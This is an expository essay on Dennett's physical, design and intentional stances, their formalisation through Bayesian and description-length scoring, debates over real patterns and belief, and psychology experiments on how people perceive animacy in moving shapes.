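# Dennett's physical and intentional stances and their formal counterparts in computation theory

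## The physical, design and intentional stances

The physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance are three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the laws of nature and the object's physical make-up. Someone taking the design stance predicts from what the object and its parts are for, and assumes they work as intended. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, attributes beliefs and desires to it, and expects it to do whatever those beliefs and desires make reasonable. All three can apply to the same object. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, someone may treat it as a mass of circuits, a piece of engineering or an opponent.

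The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) distinguished the physical, design and intentional stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He returned to the distinction in *True Believers* (1981) and in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009). According to the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he regarded *True Believers* as the flagship expression of his position. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), the computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg formalized the physical and intentional stances as two families of mathematical models and used probability theory to weigh one against the other. They left out the design stance.

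Dennett uses "intentional" in the technical sense that philosophers have used since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, to describe the way mental states are about something, such as a belief that it is raining or a desire for tea. It does not mean "on purpose", and Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to keep the two senses apart. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of a person who is trying to predict it.

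### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's 1971 example is a computer that plays chess against a person and prints its moves on paper. The person wants to predict those moves.

Predicting a computer's output from the physical stance means tracing the physics. The predictor needs to know the actual state of each component, and enough about the laws of nature to follow the input energies through the circuits until type strikes paper. The predictor need not assume anything about what the machine is for, or even that it is in working order. Dennett accepts that this method would work in principle. He dismisses the objection from quantum indeterminacy because the tiny fluctuations cancel out in a digital machine, unless someone has built in a randomiser driven by radium. In practice, there would be too many critical variables for any calculator to handle, and he calls the attempt "a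 pointless and herculean labor".

People still take the physical stance towards computers, mostly when something has gone wrong. Nobody can foresee a malfunction from the other two stances, because both assume that the machine works properly. (Dennett allows an exception for products designed to fail after a certain time.) A breakdown also often has a single obvious physical cause. If the machine is unplugged or full of flood water, that is enough to predict that it will not make a move, whereas nobody could calculate a working machine's moves from its physics. This applies to complicated artefacts; the physical stance is the ordinary one for a branch under heavy snow or a pot left on the burner.

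A predictor who knows the chess computer's program can ignore the circuits and work out the reply by following the instructions by hand from the current position. This is the design stance. It treats a system as parts with functions and assumes that each part performs its function. The predictor can choose how finely to divide the system. The chess computer's parts may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches, and each level yields its own predictions. People use the design stance in most everyday dealings with machines. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Such predictions fail when the machine malfunctions. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, as Dennett imagines in 1981, predicting its behaviour requires physics. Complexity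 can also rule out the design stance, and by Dennett's account the best chess computers had by 1971 become too complex for even their own designers to view that way.

The opponent's remaining option is to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. This requires knowing the rules and goals of chess and what information the machine has, but not its circuits or code. The opponent must assume not only that the machine works as its designers intended but also that the design is optimal, so that the machine will "choose" the most rational move. Dennett uses "rational" in a thin sense to mean optimal design relative to a weighted set of goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and a set of constraints (the rules and the starting position). The opponent therefore looks for the most rational move given those goals, those constraints and the machine's information. That information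 may include facts about the opponent. The best reply can depend on whether the computer has the information that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead, or has a weakness for knight-bishop exchanges.

Predictions from the intentional stance can go wrong in more ways than those from the other two stances. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. Several moves may be equally good. The predictor may be too weak a player to find the machine's move, as every human now is against the best chess programs. And a predictor taking the intentional stance cannot, even in principle, foresee a lapse that no rational player would commit but that a flaw in the program causes, just as one taking the design stance cannot foresee a blown transistor. Dennett calls predictions from the intentional stance "very precarious" and credits the programmers when these predictions come true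 often enough to be useful. He sees no contradiction in moving between stances. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### The intentional strategy step by step

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the intentional stance as a series of steps. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The final step is to predict that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The "ought" is essential because the predictor attributes the beliefs and desires that a well-designed system in that position would have, without looking for beliefs inside the system.

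Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Under this rule, the chess computer has true beliefs about where the pieces are but none about the weather. The rule attributes somewhat too many beliefs, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation. Someone who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool believes it because he truly does seem to see one. A chess computer is in a similar situation when its operator mistypes a move, and we can predict its reply by finding the best move in the position it has recorded.

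Desires follow the same pattern. The predictor attributes the basic ones to everyone by default: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a good means to its other ends. Ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other. Standing under a tree is evidence that a man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence that he wants to stay dry depends in turn on what he believes. Dennett admits this circularity and says that only three things anchor it: the creature's demonstrable needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption of optimal design. The circularity matters little in chess, because the rules define winning, but it matters much more for a system whose goals nobody knows in advance.

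Rationality also starts as an idealisation. The predictor first assumes that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then weakens this assumption as predictions fail. When a person does something unexpected, people usually suppose first that he did not hear, did not know, or cares less about the matter than they thought, and they question his rationality as a whole only later. Each exception makes the predictions more cumbersome, and a predictor who keeps adding exceptions eventually drops the assumption of rationality altogether and works from the design stance.

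The intentional strategy seldom predicts a single action. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have some merit, and the strategy narrows the prediction to those. It will not give a stockbroker's exact trades, though it may support a confident prediction that he will not buy utilities today.

With so many repairs available, the strategy can look unfalsifiable. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar objection to all talk of beliefs and desires, which he thought was too easy to fit to any data. Dennett answered with a prediction he was willing to bet on: of a thousand American mathematicians asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. This is a real test, which the strategy passes. But he conceded half of Skinner's case, because the prediction would hold for any competent reasoner, whatever its internal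 workings. Its success therefore neither confirms nor refutes any particular account of those workings. A theorist who explains behaviour by ascribing beliefs takes out what Dennett called "a loan of intelligence", and must eventually explain the design that produces the intelligent behaviour.

### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it should explain and predict what it does, and he thought it made no difference to the calculation whether one spoke of the computer's beliefs or of its "information-store". Ten years later, *True Believers* made the stronger claim that, for any system, being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy is "all there is to being a true believer". On this account, to believe a particular proposition is to be a system whose most predictive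 interpretation includes that proposition as a belief.

Dennett holds that people are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works once they adopt it is a perfectly objective matter. On his view, belief therefore does not depend merely on the observer's opinion. He accepts that when people deceive or contradict themselves, two interpretations may work about equally well, and that there is then no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs they have.

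The thesis admits systems as simple as a thermostat, which some readers find too generous. Beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, discusses nickel microspheres that float on water in an alternating magnetic field. They assemble themselves into snake-like chains that swim about and pick up loose spheres. Observers find it hard not to see a hungry predator, although mechanics, electrodynamics and hydrodynamics explain all of this behaviour. He concludes that predictability by the intentional strategy is necessary for being a true believer, but that a sufficient condition must be found elsewhere. This seems a strained reading of Dennett, because "all there is" rules out a further condition. The physical explanation can't disqualify the swimmers either, since Dennett takes physics to cover people too. A better reply on his behalf is that the 1981 definition requires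 behaviour that the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", and attributing a hunger for nickel to the swimmers predicts rather little beyond their pursuit of the next sphere. Dennett does not say how much prediction is enough.

### Tools for scoring an explanation

"Most predictive" is a comparison, but Dennett gave no numerical scale for it. Later formal work takes one from probability theory and information theory. Suppose a chess machine has thirty legal moves in every position, six of them sensible. The "player" hypothesis is that it wants to win and picks one of the six sensible moves at random. The "shuffler" hypothesis is that it picks any of the thirty legal moves at random.

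The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before the data come in. An observer who thinks four in five machines are shufflers gives a prior of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a machine is a player.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of what actually happened if the hypothesis is true. If the machine now plays one of the sensible moves, the likelihood is 1/6 for the player hypothesis and 1/30 for the shuffler hypothesis. The term is confusing because it sounds like the probability of the hypothesis given the data, rather than the probability of the data given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the terminology unfortunate but now unavoidable.

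The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Two competing hypotheses are easier to compare using odds, as in Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods to get the posterior odds. Here the first sensible move changes the odds of player to shuffler from 1:4 to 5:4, giving the player a posterior probability of 56%, and a second changes them to 25:4, or 86%. The player hypothesis gives any move outside the six sensible ones a probability of zero, so a single such move would rule it out permanently. Usable models of rational agents therefore allow for mistakes, which is a numerical version of Dennett's downward revision.

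A long game has a tiny probability under any hypothesis, so it is convenient to use the negative logarithm of that probability, called the negative log likelihood. Lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, each sensible move adds about 2.6 bits under the player hypothesis and about 4.9 under the shuffler hypothesis; after ten such moves the totals are 25.8 and 49.1. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that these totals are also code lengths. For every probabilistic hypothesis $H$ there is a code, the Shannon-Fano code, that encodes the data $D$ in $-\log P(D\mid H)$ bits, so the more probable a hypothesis makes the moves, the shorter their encoding. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit to one of about 1.44 bits.

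Likelihood alone is a poor score, because a hypothesis that simply listed the machine's moves in order would give them probability 1 and beat every rival. The problem with such a hypothesis is its length, and the standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that prints a given sequence and then halts. Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats "0001" 2,500 times. A program of about forty characters, or some 350 bits at eight bits per character, can print it. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record of the tosses. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, which is negligible for long sequences but can matter for short ones. No program can find the shortest program for every sequence, so in practice people use approximations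 or more restricted languages.

Manolo Martínez and a co-author define real patterns using Kolmogorov complexity. They credit Dennett with starting, in 1991, the philosophical tradition that ties the reality of a pattern to how far it lets one compress the data.

The score for a whole explanation is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the inequality behind this score. Up to a constant, the shortest program for a sequence $x$ is never longer than $K(P)-\log P(x)$, where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest description of the model $P$. The same sum appears in Bayes' rule if each hypothesis receives a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so a ten-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024. Suppose that the player hypothesis takes 50 bits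 more to state than the shuffler, because it has to specify which moves are sensible. Each sensible move then saves about 2.3 bits, so even if every move is sensible, the shuffler remains the better explanation through the twenty-first move, and the player becomes better at the twenty-second.

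## Why goals help predict animals and not planets

The intentional stance is useful when it gives predictions that nobody could get from physics with a reasonable amount of work. This is never the case for planets, because anyone who knows a planet's position and velocity at one moment, and the mass of its star, can calculate the orbit from Newton's law of gravitation, apart from small corrections for other bodies. A few numbers and a short law summarize centuries of observations. *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) uses planetary positions as an example of how science compresses data. Adding a desire to go round the Sun would make the description longer without improving its predictions.

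### What a goal adds to a prediction

Orseau and colleagues consider the suggestion that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground. A straight drop would also get it there, so the goal does not explain why the path is a parabola. Explaining the parabola requires Newtonian physics, which also predicts the landing.

People and other animals, unlike planets, are easier to predict from their goals than from physics. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, points out how easy it is to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him. A prediction from physics would have to follow the photons from the brick to the eye and the neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the motor nerves, which nobody will ever manage. The easy prediction also holds whether the brick comes from the left or the right, and whichever muscles the person uses to get out of the way. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett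 from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of predicting that an animal will go after a rabbit "somehow". This leaves the route open, so it remains true if there is a fence in the way, whereas a physicist would have to redo the calculation for each fence.

A prediction based on a supposed goal can be right every time and still be useless. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the belief and desire to fit.

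The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of it, "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command". They are about equally long, and each predicts when the heating will come on. Dennett says that even the word "temperature" attributes too much to the thermostat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other sensors and switches. He then imagines an improved thermostat that can see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With these improvements, he argues, its states come to be about heat and about this room in particular. The improvements also make the first kind of description much longer than the second. A list of everything the machine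 does in response to everything it detects would now take many pages, while "it keeps the room warm at low cost" is as short as before.

Describing a system by its goal can be useful even if the system does not plan. AlphaGo, the go program that DeepMind presented in 2016, contained a policy network, a neural network that maps a board position to a move. The network is entirely reactive, but Orseau and colleagues note that it plays at a high level even without the program's search through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal description "it wants to win at go" is six words long.

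To predict a move from those six words, however, someone has to work out which moves help to win, and in go that is hard. A strong player can predict a good deal from the goal, while a beginner can predict almost nothing. The length of a description is separate from the work of drawing predictions from it, so a goal can be very short and still take a lot of work to use.

### What the Martians miss

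If the intentional stance is justified by what is practical for us, people might seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures as limited as we are. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without needing to mention beliefs.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

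He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone, and they hear her say that someone is coming home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including how the car slows down at a crossroads five miles away and so avoids a collision. The human knows nothing about the crossroads. To the Martian, Dennett thinks, this success would look like magic. (He admits a flaw in the story: a Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win.)

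The share order seems to meet the objection better than the telephone call does. By hypothesis the Martians predict everything that happens, so the intentional stance cannot be indispensable for prediction as such. They lack a general statement of which changes in the broker's movements would have affected the market. They could calculate the outcome of each variation separately, but they would never finish, and the variations that count as ordering 500 shares have nothing obvious in common at the level of particles.

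### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* offers a test, missing from *True Believers*, for whether a pattern is real or imagined. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, making five black bars, a pattern he calls "bar code". His program also added random noise, in proportions that varied between frames. A bit map, which lists the dots one at a time, can transmit any frame exactly in 900 bits. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

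Noise makes the description longer. A nearly clean frame can be described as bar code with a few exceptions, and naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits. With 1% noise there are nine wrong dots, so the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits. With 10% noise the list takes 900 bits and saves nothing. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise, so they need a better code. If the model is "bar code, with each dot wrong with probability 1/4", the negative log likelihood is 0.415 bits for each of the 675 correct dots and 2 bits for each of the 225 wrong ones, or about 730 bits in total. That leaves about 170 bits for stating the pattern itself. Another of Dennett's frames has 50% noise, so every dot takes one bit, the total is 900, and the code saves nothing. The same program printed this frame, but nobody could tell it from random dots, and Dennett is prepared to say that the pattern is not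 there.

The best description often tolerates some errors. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, works this out for the sixteen-bit string 0110111001101110. He adds the length of each model to the number of digits it gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits for the model and 10 for the errors. "Repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 and 2, and copying out the whole string costs 16. The second model therefore wins, with a total of 10. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so a model that he does not list would cost 8 bits and make no errors. By Dennett's criterion that pattern is real even if nobody notices it. (The totals ignore the cost of the instruction to repeat.)

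Dennett uses the Game of Life, a toy world devised by the mathematician John Conway, to connect simple physics with minds. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the world's entire physics, so anyone who applies it to every cell can predict the future without error.

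A glider occupies a three-by-three block of cells in which the whole bottom row, the middle cell of the top row and the right-hand cell of the middle row are on. At each tick, the rule turns two of the glider's five cells off and two other cells on. After four ticks, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The cells themselves cannot move, but everyone who watches sees an object travelling diagonally across the screen.

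On a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand, the bit map of a single moment takes a million bits. If the grid contains one glider and nothing else, someone who knows what a glider is can describe it in about 24 bits, using twenty for the glider's position and four for its direction and stage in its cycle. She can also easily predict where it will be 400 ticks later, which is 100 cells further down and 100 further across. An observer who knew only the rule would have to apply it for each of the 400 ticks. Even if she checked only the 25 cells in and around the glider each time, she would need 10,000 cell checks.

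This example also shows a weakness in Dennett's test. The rule and the starting position together give a short description of everything that will ever happen on the grid, and it is never wrong. Describing the grid in terms of gliders makes predictions take less calculation, but the description is not much shorter. Dennett's test compares a description only with the bit map and ignores the calculation needed to make predictions from it, even though that is what distinguishes the stances in most of his examples.

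Predicting from goals can save an enormous amount of calculation. In principle, gliders and other Life objects can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. One self-reproducing design would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. Someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

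### Are beliefs useful fictions?

If people attribute beliefs because it helps them predict, beliefs may be no more than useful fictions. This view is called instrumentalism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Champagne quotes, said its great virtue is that "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". Critics have often accused Dennett of instrumentalism.

When Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, one critic replied that centres of gravity are only convenient simplifications, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett asks readers to consider his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Centres of gravity are worth calling real because they help to describe real forces. He defends beliefs in a similar way. Whether a description is more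 efficient than the bit map is a mathematical fact, and whether its predictions come true is an empirical one. People who bet on what others will do, using ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, do much better than chance. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but the people who got rich from those patterns did so by selling them, not by betting on them.

Observers still have a choice of interpretation, because the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the behaviour of a woman, Ella. They attribute somewhat different beliefs to her, and both predict well over the years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper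 fact to decide between the two interpretations, as in cases of self-deception. He calls his position mild realism.

Fodor wanted more than this. As Dennett (1988) summarises his position, beliefs and desires are real states with causal roles and determinate contents. Fodor thought they were sentences in a "language of thought" in the brain, so the pattern in people's behaviour is a blurred copy of a cleaner pattern inside their heads, much as the noisy frames are blurred copies of a perfect bar code in the program. Dennett answers with a different way of making frames. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly applied a simple procedure that made small groups of dots take the colour of their majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although there was no instruction to print ten black and ten white dots. Evolution and learning might likewise produce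 roughly rational behaviour without any rules of reasoning written in the brain, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamics without representing it. Fodor could still be right, and in *True Believers* Dennett even expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct. But the example shows that Fodor needs evidence from inside the brain, because success in predicting behaviour is not enough.

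The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether. Dennett replies that a description in terms of neurons will no doubt be more accurate, but may be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use. Champagne constructs a defence for Churchland, arguing that matter contains no noise, so a complete science should leave nothing out and give no weight to convenience. Champagne then answers that Newton's laws leave things out too, and that a science that did not compress its data would be just a collection of records. That seems right, but Churchland could accept compression and still bet that neuroscience will find a better compressed description than "she believes" and "she wants".

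McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects Dennett's test for real patterns. Any set of data equals any pattern plus a remainder, so anyone who calls only some patterns real must say how they differ from the rest. McAllister argues that compression cannot be the difference. When a real cause leaves a pattern in some data, we can change the other influences on the data so that a pattern nothing caused gives the shorter description. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. His argument shows that compression is an unreliable guide to causes. But most arbitrary patterns need a remainder at least as long as the bit map, so they fail Dennett's test. Dennett also already accepts that enough noise can destroy a pattern while its cause remains.

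A worse problem for the intentional stance is that Dennett's test is too easy to pass. "It wants to stay where it is" describes a year of the lectern's positions in far fewer bits than a minute-by-minute record would take. The lectern's desire therefore passes the test, and we can exclude it only by comparing it with the simpler "it stays where it is". James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in 2007, which McAllister sets out. A real pattern must support predictions about new cases, and no other real pattern of lower "logical depth" may support the same predictions. Logical depth is roughly the computing time needed to get from a short description to the data, so this criterion also takes account of the computation that Dennett's leaves out. McAllister objects that it allows only one real pattern in any set of data, for no better reason than convenience. For the lectern,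 at least, comparing rival descriptions gives the right answer.

### Using later events to predict earlier ones

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) object that Dennett's account is circular, because he defines the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires, then defines a believer as something the intentional stance predicts well. They try instead to derive something like goals and beliefs from ordinary scientific reasoning. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who has no concept of a mind and treats everything as a physical object.

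An observer studies a small blob that starts each trial at the same place on the floor. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, falls out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. The observer has no record of the blob's path, only of its top speed and where it ends up. In more than 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the chute the ball comes out of by the five-second mark. She wants to predict which side of the midline the blob will be on after three seconds. She knows where it will probably be two seconds later and how far it can travel in that time. If it could not get there from the wrong side, it is probably already on the correct side.

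McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. The scientist uses an event she can predict to work out an earlier one that she could not predict directly, without assuming that the future causes the past. In their numerical example, the ball's release settings favour the left chute in half the trials, the ball goes where the settings indicate 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the same chute as the ball 90% of the time. If the settings favour the left, the blob can go right only if the ball goes against the settings or the blob misses the ball. The probability of a left setting and a blob that goes right is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, so the probability of a left setting and a blob that goes left is at least 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39. Given a left setting, the blob therefore goes left at least 0.39/0.5 = 78% of the time. This is a worst case, which assumes that all the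 blob's misses happen when the ball falls on the left.

A goal-like description helps when the outcome is easier to describe than the conditions that lead to it. The scientist could in principle predict where the blob ends up from the release settings alone. But the slope is so uneven that the settings that send the ball left have no visible pattern, so she would have to list them. "The blob ends up where the ball falls" is much shorter than that list. If balls released to the left always fell to the left, she would have no reason to mention where the ball ends up.

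McGregor and Chrisley then change the experiment so that the scientist needs to attribute beliefs to the blob. After the ball has started rolling towards the first chute, a lead-lined box closes around the slope, and the scientist switches on a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball to the second chute. If she relied only on the blob's usual success, she would predict that the blob will go to the second chute. But she also knows that no influence from inside the box can reach the blob, so it must move as it would have without the magnet, towards the first chute. To predict this, she has to consider what would bring the blob to the ball in an imagined world without the magnet. That world plays the part of a false belief, and meeting the ball that of a goal. In general, an agent should do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

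This argument changes how we read Dennett's telephone story. McGregor and Chrisley describe a rock rolling down a rough slope with a line painted halfway down. A person who sees nothing for the rock to catch on predicts that it will reach the bottom and therefore cross the line. A Martian who could only calculate forwards, bounce by bounce, would find this prediction as miraculous as the one about Mrs Gardner's visitors, even though the rock has no mind. The argument also qualifies the verdict on the falling stone. Knowing that a stone will end up on the ground is enough to predict that it will pass a window on the way down, though not to predict its parabola.

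A definition of belief must still exclude the rock. Suppose a doormat lies at the bottom of the slope, where the rock always ends up, and somebody removes it while the rock is rolling. The rock goes to where the mat was, as if it believed that the mat was still there. McGregor and Chrisley can exclude this case because they require that reasoning from the outcome be the most practical way to predict, and "it rolls to the bottom" is simpler than any description that mentions the mat. But excluding the rock then depends largely on a comparison with simpler descriptions, as excluding the lectern did.

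### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett offers a way to tell when a simpler description is not enough. He holds that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He calls this the unity condition, and he thinks Dennett often relies on it without making it part of his theory.

A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and since that covers all the facts, saying that the creature wants food would add nothing. Another animal might respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing, and get food each time. All the situations have in common is that the animal can do something to get food, and all the movements have in common is that they get it. Nobody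 can describe the group of situations or the group of movements without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks that this is what entitles us to say that the animal wants food and thinks its actions will get it.

The condition has to allow for mistakes, so Bennett includes situations that seem to the animal like ones in which it could get food. An animal that snaps at flies may sometimes swallow a bit of bark that the wind blows past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may just want something small and dark. To tell which, Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and was mistaken about the bark.

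Thermostats fail the unity condition because "below this temperature, switch on" covers everything they do. Orseau and colleagues find two descriptions of similar length, but Bennett would accept only the mechanical one. AlphaGo's policy network is harder to classify. It is a single mechanism that turns positions into moves, which counts against its meeting the condition. But the positions in which it makes a given move may share no simple feature except that the move is good there, which is the kind of unity Bennett requires.

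A pattern in an animal's past behaviour could still be a coincidence, so it isn't enough to predict what the animal will do next. Bennett gives two possible reasons to expect an animal that has run, swum and climbed to get food to dig for it tomorrow. The animal may have inherited many separate mechanisms that survived in its ancestors because they brought in food, and a mechanism for digging may well be among them. Or it may learn from experience which actions bring food, and so may already have learned to dig without anyone seeing it.

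## How people tell agents from objects

Dennett and Bennett ask when it is useful to explain behaviour by goals. Psychologists have studied when people actually do this, mostly by showing them simple shapes moving on a screen. A triangle has no face and no known purpose, so viewers can only judge it by how it moves, what is around it, or what the experimenter told them.

### Triangles that fight

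In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard cut-outs and moving them slightly between exposures. All the viewers were undergraduate women, and each saw the film twice.

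The first group of 34 only had to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people (two wrote about birds), and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with the smaller man. The one exception used almost entirely geometric terms, though she once called the large triangle "he".

The second group, of 36, was told to treat the shapes as people, so their use of human terms proves nothing. But they also agreed with each other surprisingly often. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection. A third group, of 44, was told the same but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

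In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc move around the house behind the large triangle instead of in front of it. Of the nine viewers who made clear who they thought was responsible for this, four said the small shapes were chasing the large one and five said the large one was leading them. Those who saw a chase tended to think the large triangle was timid or guilty, while one viewer who saw it leading took it for a businessman showing off a house. As with Dennett's Brown and Jones, the same movements supported more than one interpretation.

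Heider and Simmel used a few human terms in their own summary of the film, because purely geometrical ones would have made it "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Dennett values this economy of description. But the viewers described events they had already seen, and nobody asked them to predict what would happen next. Heider and Simmel had also arranged the movements into scenes of fighting and chasing, so a story about goals was likely to fit.

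Later work suggests that the effect depends much more on motion than on shape. *Perceptual causality and animacy* (Scholl and Tremoulet, 2000) reviews an experiment with two degraded versions of the film. Blurring the shapes into coarse blocks hardly changed what viewers reported, but making the motion coarse and jerky greatly reduced the impression of life.

### Collisions and changes of direction

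People also see forces in moving shapes. The psychologist Albert Michotte studied this in a 1946 book. In his basic display, one small object moves until it touches another and stops, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. Viewers see the first object push the second. If there is a pause before the second object moves, or a gap between the two, the impression disappears. Michotte thought everyone saw the push at once, but in later studies only 65% to 85% of people reported it on first viewing.

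If the second object repeatedly darts away just before the first one reaches it, viewers see a chase instead of a push, with one creature trying to catch another. One possible explanation is that people look for an outside cause of the movement and, if they find none, conclude that the object moved itself. Stewart proposed a similar rule, that an object looks alive when its motion would require a hidden source of energy. When she tested it with a ball moving among stationary bars, viewers disagreed about many of the movements that should have looked alive under the rule. Scholl and Tremoulet report that only three kinds consistently looked alive: starting from rest, turning to avoid a collision, and heading straight for a goal.

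In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman tried to find the simplest motion that looks alive. A white particle crossed an empty dark screen at constant speed for 375 milliseconds. It then changed speed and direction at the same instant and continued for another 375 milliseconds. Viewers rated how alive it looked on a seven-point scale. Ratings rose with the size of the turn and with the final speed.

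The particle was either a dot or a rectangle. Rectangles that turned to face their new direction of travel looked the most alive, followed by the dots. Rectangles that kept their old orientation did not look alive to most viewers. But they followed the same paths as the dots, with the same changes of speed, so Stewart's rule cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Motion, context and animacy*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2001) contrasted a physical explanation of the dot's motion with an intentional one by adding a stationary rectangle to the screen. In some displays, the dot changed velocity just as it reached the rectangle, so it seemed to hit it, and viewers tended not to see the dot as alive. In others, the dot changed velocity in empty space and then headed straight for the rectangle, and viewers gave it high animacy ratings.

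The apparent collisions had this effect whether or not the dot left the rectangle in the direction that Newton's laws predict. An apparent physical cause therefore seems to be enough to make people explain a motion physically, even when that cause would not have produced the motion.

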